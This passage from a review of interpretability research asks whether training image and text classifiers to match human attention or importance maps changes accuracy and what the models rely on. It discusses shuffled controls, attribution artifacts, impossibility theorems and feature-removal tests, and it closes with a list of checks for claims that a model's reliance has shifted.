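| No cues, some answers pushed to zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The irrelevant and random cues helped as much as the human ones. Versions trained on different cues also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% or more of them. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalty works by making the network fit its training data less well, so that it loses what it learned about which answers were common. This explains why accuracy fell on both the training data and the ordinary test. They confirmed it with the method in the last row, which uses no cues. On 1% of the training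 examples, this method pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one, and it gained about as much as the methods that use cues.

Training with human cues probably improved alignment a little, but the better accuracy came from something else. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three that mattered most to people. With human cues, this happened for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, more often than with the other cues.

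Human maps can sometimes improve accuracy, however. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined several penalties to train a network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when it saw only unimportant regions, have low attributions on unimportant regions, and match the human map. On a dataset of artificial scenes, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions with a changed distribution of answers. Random maps did not produce the improvement, so the content of the maps mattered here.

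*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) suggests another reason for the earlier failure. These networks often receive a computed description of the image regions instead of the pixels, and the description may leave out or misidentify the relevant object. If the object is missing from the input, no penalty can teach the network to rely on it. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this in the evaluation, the methods were much more effective.

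### Correct and shuffled gaze

Knights trained a vision transformer on Salicon's maps of human attention and included a shuffled control. One part of the penalty measured how far the network's attention map was from the human map. The other measured how far the network's final internal summary of the image, from which it computes its answer, had moved from the original network's. Only the attention layers, about a third of the parameters, could change.

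The network trained on correct maps agreed with people more closely than the original network or the shuffled control did on all five scores. Knights also tested for three general tendencies in human gaze. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention density, and the third gives the spread of attention, where a lower number means attention is more concentrated.

| | Original | Shuffled maps | Correct maps | People |
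|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over things | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Preference for small objects over large ones | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of attention (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

The shuffled maps produced about half of the first change, 40% of the second and over a quarter of the third. With only the original network for comparison, these portions would also have seemed to come from training on where people looked in each picture. Shuffled maps still contain what human gaze has in common across pictures, such as a tendency to look at the centre, and this may have been enough to produce part of each change.

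Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, on distorted ones, and on photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. Knights reported Bayes factors of 222, 243 and 89 in favor of no change. A factor of 222 means that the results were 222 times as likely if accuracy had stayed the same as if it had changed.

This part of the result is less surprising given that the second penalty directly discouraged changes to the summary behind the network's answers. If that summary had stayed exactly the same for every possible image, the network's output and its reliance on every feature would also have stayed the same, even as its attention moved towards the places people look. The penalty only discouraged changes on the training images, so reliance could still have changed somewhat. But the lack of a drop in accuracy and a small change in reliance may be the same result described in two ways.

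### The reversal on ResNet-50

When Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the correlation between the network's importance maps and human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that vision transformers are uniquely suited to this training because they have separate attention layers, whereas in a convolutional network attention is not separate from the rest of the computation.

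I doubt that this is the main reason. Fel and colleagues' harmonizer raised both alignment and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so convolutional networks can learn from human maps. Knights' two experiments differed in more than the type of network. For ResNet-50, the attributions came from Grad-CAM instead of attention weights, only the last block of layers could change, and the weight on the human maps was 0.01 instead of 1. Training also made the network worse at what it was meant to improve, which suggests a problem with the optimisation. Repeating the experiment with input gradients and several different weights on the human maps would help distinguish these explanations.

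### Gaze in worked examples

Sarch and colleagues' vision-language models learned from worked examples, some based on gaze data, rather than from an attribution penalty. Their alignment score covers only the locations a model names, so we can't compare it with the attribution scores above.

The table shows accuracy and alignment (in bits per fixation) after training on the worked examples, and again after reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data. The original model had an accuracy of 55.5% and an alignment of 0.46.

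| Worked examples based on | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze data | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Fixations and people's spoken reasoning | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
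| Fixations as a loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Loose guide, shuffled | 63.4% | 0.68 | – | – |

Shuffling the fixations removed almost all of the alignment but changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. As in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, the correct human data were no better for accuracy than the shuffled data, but here they had a large effect on alignment. The models trained on correct and shuffled fixations were both about 8 points less accurate than the model trained without gaze data. People look at many places that turn out not to matter, and a model that has to write a step for each of them often repeats itself.

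Shuffling the fixations had a much smaller effect when they were only a loose guide. The larger model that wrote these worked examples was told to rely on the image if it disagreed with the fixations, so it could mostly ignore fixations from the wrong picture. The result was close to training without gaze data. How much a shuffled control lowers alignment therefore depends partly on how strictly the method enforces the maps.

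Reinforcement learning raised alignment in four of the five conditions, although one of the increases, from 0.96 to 1.02, is within the measurement error. It also narrowed the gap between the conditions from 0.33 bits to 0.16. Rewarding correct answers and a format that names at least one location seems to lead models to many of the same places as gaze data do. For the model with loose guidance, the share of human fixations near a named location rose from 42% to 60%, while the share of named locations near a fixation stayed at about 84%.

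Training with gaze data made the model more likely to name locations that matched what the text was describing. Sarch and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each named location was on or near the thing described. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of locations met this test for the model with loose gaze guidance, compared with 79.8% for the one without gaze data. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the AI model's judgements in 90% of cases. Overall, the models trained with and without gaze data gave equally accurate answers.

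### Human maps as incomplete guidance

It makes sense to treat fixations as a loose guide because human maps leave out valid evidence. A network penalised for using anything outside the map may learn to ignore features that would have helped. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the human mask as weak and possibly incomplete guidance, and its attribution penalty covers only the regions outside the mask that appear to matter to the network's answer.

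Their method divides the image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that supports the correct class $y$. The value of a set $R$ is

$$F(R) = p(y\mid \text{only } R \text{ visible}) + 1 - p(y\mid R \text{ hidden})$$

so a set is valuable if the network can recognise the object from it and can't do so without it. The search adds one region at a time. If the first region lies outside the mask, the penalty is that region's value. Each later region outside the mask adds a penalty only if it increases the value of the set. An outside region that the search never selects costs nothing. The penalty applies at every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a confidence above 75%.

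Chen and colleagues compared this with two controls that used the same masks but no attribution penalty. One randomly blanked out backgrounds during training, and the other pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images. The table gives accuracy on the original images.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Blanked backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
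| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, vision transformer | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, vision transformer | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was almost 15 points, for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. Both controls gained just as much, so the attribution penalty wasn't necessary for this improvement. The best evidence for the penalty is ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S, where it beat the better control by more than 2 points. The penalty came first in three of the six rows and had the highest average. For someone who has masks and only wants better accuracy, editing the backgrounds is probably the better first thing to try, since it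 is simpler and often works about as well.

A map can also highlight valid evidence that doesn't separate similar classes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes this problem for word-importance maps made by large language models instead of people. In a request to a voice assistant, "alarm" is clearly important but, unlike "check", it can't distinguish setting an alarm from asking about one. If a penalty makes a network rely more on "alarm", the network may confuse the two requests more often. People who highlight the obvious words could cause the same problem.

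### Scoring a model with its own training target

When a network is trained to have low gradients on a shortcut, finding low gradients there shows only that the training worked. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) tested how far this improvement carries over to other attribution methods. It used digits with grey squares, as Ross and colleagues had, and measured the percentage of the square's pixels that each method marked as important. One method was LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. The last column shows a network trained with additional, corrected examples instead of an attribution penalty.

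| | No correction | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.9% |

Each penalty worked best on the attribution method it targeted. The penalty on input gradients reduced the input-gradient score to zero, but LIME still marked 32.1% of the square. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network still relied on the wrong reasons.

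The accuracy figures make me doubt this. The shades were random in the test, and the network scored 98.8%, the same as one that had never seen the squares in training. All three corrected networks also had similar LIME scores, between 32% and 37%, which could be roughly the score LIME gives even when the square has no effect. Running LIME on the network trained without squares would show whether it is. Either way, we can learn very little from the 0.0%, because the penalty would have pushed it towards zero whether or not the network's other attributions changed.

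HINT, which rewards attributions on the digit instead of penalising those on the square, shows the opposite mismatch. It raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, yet the input-gradient score for the square barely changed, from 23.1% to 21.9%, and the Grad-CAM score rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. On a similar dataset with pictures of clothing, HINT did not improve accuracy (58.2%, compared with 58.3% without correction), so encouraging a network to use the right feature doesn't necessarily stop it from using the wrong one as well. The penalty on input gradients raised accuracy on that dataset to 89.4%.

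To avoid circularity, Chen and colleagues scored their networks with two attribution methods they had not used in training. The share of images where the highest attribution fell on the object rose in five of six comparisons. For ResNet-101, it rose from 40% to 46% by one method and from 38% to 49% by the other. The networks are therefore unlikely to have learned only to satisfy one particular method. Chen and colleagues still warn that such overlap doesn't prove that a network's answer depends on the object.

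Knights considers whether the tuned vision transformer simply copied where people look. The main argument against this is that the original network preferred large objects and the tuned one preferred small ones, as people do, even though the training didn't explicitly involve size. I don't think this rules out copying. On the scale in the table above, the original network scored −0.007 and people scored 0.030, so a mix of four-fifths the network's old attention and one-fifth people's would already favor small objects.

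Independent tests can also show that agreement with people matters less than researchers hoped. Ying and colleagues found that agreement between attributions and the human map went with more accurate answers only when the attributions also correctly reflected what the network was using. They also measured whether each model was right for the right reasons, but these measures were no better than ordinary accuracy at predicting how well the model would do on questions with a changed distribution of answers.

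## Does a shift in attribution show a shift in reliance?

A shift in attribution does not by itself show a shift in reliance, because training can change a model's attributions on every input without changing any of its output probabilities. Training can also make a model depend on a new feature while its attributions hardly change.

### The same probabilities with different gradients

A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to the score of every class, it cancels:

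$$\frac{e^{S_y+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_y}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_y}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} = p_y(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score doesn't change how the network classifies, but it changes each score's gradient by $\partial g/\partial x_i$. Since $g$ can be any function of the input, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single class score can take almost any form without affecting the classification.

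Suppose a network's score is $3f + l$ for "pomeranian" and $f + l$ for "tennis ball", where $f$ is the amount of dog's face in the picture and $l$ the amount of lawn. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, $2f$, so the lawn has no effect on them. Further training adds $4l$ to both scores. This leaves the probabilities unchanged for every picture, but the gradient of the "pomeranian" score goes from (3, 1) to (3, 5), and the face's share of the attribution falls from 75% to 37.5%.

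Subtracting one checkpoint's attribution from the other's doesn't necessarily remove the part of the class scores that all classes share. If that part is $g^{\text{ref}}$ before training and $g^{\text{new}}$ afterwards, the delta attribution includes the gradient of $g^{\text{new}} - g^{\text{ref}}$. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't keep the shared part constant. Occlusion and integrated gradients have the same problem when they explain a class score, because they are linear in that score and so include their own attribution of $g$.

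The solution is to explain an output that depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour the probability itself and suggest its logarithm as an alternative. Both have the drawback that their gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. The log-odds avoid this:

$$\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = S_y - \log\sum_{k\neq y}e^{S_k}$$

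Here $g$ cancels too, and with two classes the log-odds are the difference between the scores. In the example, the gradient of the log-odds is (2, 0) before and after training.

The shared part can matter in real experiments. Adding $g$ to every score multiplies the sum of $e^{S_k}$ by $e^g$. Chang Ortega and colleagues' generative objective uses that sum, so the objective acts directly on the part of the scores that classification ignores. Srinivas and Fleuret found that a related kind of training made an image network's gradients more structured and better as explanations, although its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If Chang Ortega and colleagues' maps explained raw class scores, some of the rise in agreement with ClickMe could also come from changes in the shared part. Their test with conflicting shapes and textures avoids this problem because it used the networks' answers, which the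 shared part doesn't affect.

Attributions can also differ between networks with identical outputs because of how the inputs are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks, while input gradients gave the same map for both. Using a black image as the baseline for each network removed the difference.

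### Planting a feature and following it through training

To test whether attributions track reliance, researchers need models whose reliance they already know. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. They altered the images in one of the new classes, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring them. The birds themselves no longer helped predict the label, so a network could do well only by using the alteration.

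Seventy of the 100 networks reached over 95% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution should fall in the region that the alteration affects. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding many combinations of features, did best of the five methods. It put 69% of the attribution in that region on average, when the region covered 40% of the image.

They also computed attributions during training, which is the most direct test of whether attributions can reveal a change in reliance. As accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, the network must rely increasingly on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too. Of the 25 combinations of method and alteration, only SHAP with watermarks showed this rise consistently. For the others, the trend was weak or noisy.

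Attention weights did badly at identifying which words a network relied on. In one experiment, the only clue to a beer review's label was whether its articles were "a" or "the". The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Reliance may therefore have changed during fine-tuning even where attention weights stayed the same, as they did in some of the BERT comparisons.

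A network can also use the absence of a feature. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on photographs with a planted patch that often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep but couldn't highlight the patch, because it was not in the picture.

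Other tests have had mixed results. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) trained networks on brain scans with artificial lesions. More extensive fine-tuning produced attribution maps that matched the lesions better, but their quality varied so much between scans that a single map was unreliable. *Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the rate of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% and measured attributions to real concepts in the images. These attributions should fall as the classifier's accuracy on clean images falls. For one method on photographs of faces, they tended to rise instead (a correlation of −0.84 with accuracy), mainly because they jumped when the shortcut rate reached 100%.

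In these tests, a method's accuracy also depends on which output it explains. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integrated gradients and similar methods located planted triggers better when they explained raw scores, while the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. An output that removes the ambiguity may therefore make a particular method less accurate, so it is worth testing the method with that output first.

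Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network uses all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The team therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) likewise argues that artificial data give trustworthy answers only with handcrafted models. The problem affects *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which places shapes on busy backgrounds and treats the whole shape as the correct attribution map, although a network might recognise a square from its corners alone. Zhou and colleagues' test is less vulnerable, because a network that used only one corner of the watermark should still have all its attribution inside the region.

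### Gradients on a part of the image that the network ignores

Shah and colleagues built a test called BlockMNIST to see whether input gradients highlight the features that determine the label. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half, randomly the top or bottom, and a fixed pattern that carries no information in the other. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the answers. Yet the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

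When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They use the term **feature leakage** for cases where the gradient for one image highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. For example, suppose a model's score is $x_{\text{top}} + x_{\text{bottom}}$, and the evidence is 1 in one half of the image and 0 in the other. The gradient is (1, 1) for every image, because evidence in either half would raise the score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1, 0) when the evidence is at the top.

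A more flexible network could avoid the leak, but training may not lead it to do so. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a simplified dataset, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradients are equally large in every block where evidence can appear and zero in all other blocks.

Adversarially trained networks avoided this problem on BlockMNIST because their gradients highlighted only the digit. With an ordinary network as the reference and an adversarially trained one as the new model, the share of attribution on the digit would rise sharply, even though both networks classify from the digit. This makes it more plausible that cleaner gradients explain part of the adversarially trained ResNet50's high score in the 2025 ClickMe comparison.

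Shah and colleagues also tested natural photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients and trained new networks on each version. For ordinary ResNets on two datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label when less than 40% of pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The new networks may use different pixels from the original, so this test shows which pixels contain information about the label but doesn't directly measure which ones the original network relies on.

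### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. They are also linear. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods with these two properties can fail completely to show how a model responds to small changes to an input.

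To see why, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and the score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method must then give the feature an attribution of 1, however the score changes in between.

| Score between 0 and 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | Score rises |
| Reaches 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | None |
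| Reaches 2 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | Score falls |

The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model with both, as long as the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline lies outside the region of interest. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. In the worst case,

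$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent. Guessing at random does equally well.

The result also applies to changes in attribution, because a delta attribution is an attribution of the difference between two models. If training turns the first model in the table into the third, the delta attribution is zero, even though the model's response to a small increase has reversed.

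The theorem doesn't prove that trained networks usually behave like these examples, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results are weak evidence about reliance on something as large as a dog's face.

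Several useful inferences are still possible. The gradient correctly shows the effect of sufficiently small changes, and methods that are both complete and linear work for linear models. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that reach the baseline. In the one-feature example, the attribution correctly gives the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value. This isn't guaranteed when many features interact, and checking that the attributions add up doesn't help because, as Sarpong and Commey note, complete methods pass that check automatically.

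Treating related features as a group may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to whole groups. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on changed inputs. In their example, if the output's rate of change has a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%.

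### Measuring the change by removing features

For human-important features, the direct test is to remove them before and after training and see how much accuracy falls. Removing any part of an input can hurt accuracy, so the test also needs an equal amount of other input for comparison. If $\text{Acc}_{-H}$ is the accuracy without the human-important features and $\text{Acc}_{-R}$ the accuracy without an equal amount of the rest, the extra loss is

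$$E = (\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{-H}) - (\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{-R}) = \text{Acc}_{-R} - \text{Acc}_{-H}$$

and the change due to training is $\Delta E = E^{\text{new}} - E^{\text{ref}}$. These invented numbers show two possible results of training the same model:

| | Whole input | Without human-important features | Without equal amount of other input | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
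| After training A | 90% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| After training B | 90% | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

Removing the human-important features lowers performance by 15 points before training, 40 after training A and 30 after training B. The larger drop after training B doesn't by itself show increased reliance on these features, because the model is then just as sensitive to losing other parts of the input. $\Delta E$ is −9 points for training B, compared with +23 for training A.

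Fayyaz and colleagues' masking results allow a similar calculation, using changed answers instead of lost accuracy. Before fine-tuning, masking highlighted words changed Mistral's answers on the inference task 0.4 percentage points more often than masking random words did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 23.0 points. On the biographies, it fell from 38.5 points to 11.5. Gradient alignment rose on both tasks, and rose more on the biographies. Alignment can therefore increase while the effect of removing the features either grows or shrinks.

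Removal can also target a property spread over the whole image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disrupted shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. Twenty people kept 76% of their original accuracy. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 28%, and one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from training.

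Burgert and colleagues suggest that the modern recipe may encourage the network to use a broader range of features. But the recipe also trains the network on more heavily altered copies of the images (stronger augmentation). This may make shuffled images less unfamiliar to the network, so some of the 34-point gap may be unrelated to reliance on shape.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) searches the training data for attributes correlated with the label, then tests which of them the classifier uses, because it may use only some of them.

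### Unfamiliar inputs and redundant features

A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in most training sets. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly, even when they removed the least relevant patches first. With half of each image missing, it often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". A vision transformer did much better because it can skip the missing patches instead of receiving black ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples.

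The effect of unfamiliar input may differ between checkpoints. When Jain, Salman and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable. Any training with blanked-out or cropped images could have a similar effect, which might look like lower reliance in a removal test. Comparing with the removal of an equal amount of other input solves this only if unfamiliarity affects the model equally in both cases. The effects may differ if, for example, one blank area has the outline of a dog. Using outlines from other images for both removals would reduce this problem.

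The random seed can also affect attributions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask symbol, which the model never saw in that training, so its answer depends largely on its starting parameters and other training settings. They propose adding masked copies of the inputs to the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But this produces a different model, so it can't show what the original training did.

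Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the fraction of masked inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $r_k$ is the same fraction for complete inputs. If a model classifies 50% of complete brain scans as healthy but 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.28 bits. The correction multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with the matrix and constants chosen so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on complete ones. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction.

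To measure change, one would fit the corrections separately for each checkpoint, using randomly chosen masks. Fitting them on inputs without the human-important features could hide the loss the test is meant to measure.

Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with either the human-important features or the rest of the input, and 50% accurate with neither. Removing either one doesn't change its accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. If the model could use only the human-important features before training, the drop in accuracy from removing them shrinks from 40 points to zero, just because the model has learned a second way to reach the answer. This could have happened with the biographies.

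Testing each part alone reveals the redundancy. We can also average what the human-important features add when nothing else is visible and what they add to the rest of the input:

$$v_H = \tfrac12\big[(\text{Acc}_{H\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{neither}}) + (\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{-H})\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide accuracy between planted and original features. In the example, the Shapley value of the human-important features falls from 40 to 20 points. The model now relies on two sources, but it can still reach 90% accuracy from the human-important features alone.

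### Checks for a reported shift

The following checks would make a reported shift in reliance credible. The first three concern the attributions, and the others test the model's behaviour.

1. **Try the method on a known case.** Zhou and colleagues recommend training models that must use a certain feature and checking that the attribution method highlights it. To study change, the attribution should also rise as the model learns to use the feature. A method that fails a parameter randomisation test isn't worth trying.
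2. **Explain the same output with the same baseline.** The log-odds of the true class are a good choice. If the shift appears in the raw class score but not in the log-odds, it may come only from the part that all the class scores share.
3. **Repeat the training and test the whole dataset.** *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks blocks of the image by attribution and compares the rankings across sets of three models with permutation tests. For a before-and-after comparison, one could randomly swap the two labels within each training run. Five runs allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.03.
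4. **Compare with a control model.** It should have the same amount of training without the ingredient under study. If that ingredient is a set of human importance maps, a shuffled control is useful too.
5. **Remove the features at both checkpoints.** Remove an equal amount of other input for comparison, and try more than one replacement, such as blurring and natural content from another image. Measure the effect on accuracy or probabilities, since Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to raw scores applies here too. Report how far masking shifts the class frequencies at each checkpoint.
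6. **Test the features alone.** If the model still does well with only the human-important features visible, a smaller loss from removing them may just mean that it has learned to use other evidence as well. Activation patching, as in Ciaperoni and colleagues' work, can then help locate the change inside the network.
7. **Predict behaviour on new inputs where the features disagree.** If training has moved a bird classifier from the background to the bird, it should make fewer mistakes on water birds photographed on land. The improvement should be largest for the pictures whose attributions shifted most, and researchers should write down that prediction before running the test.
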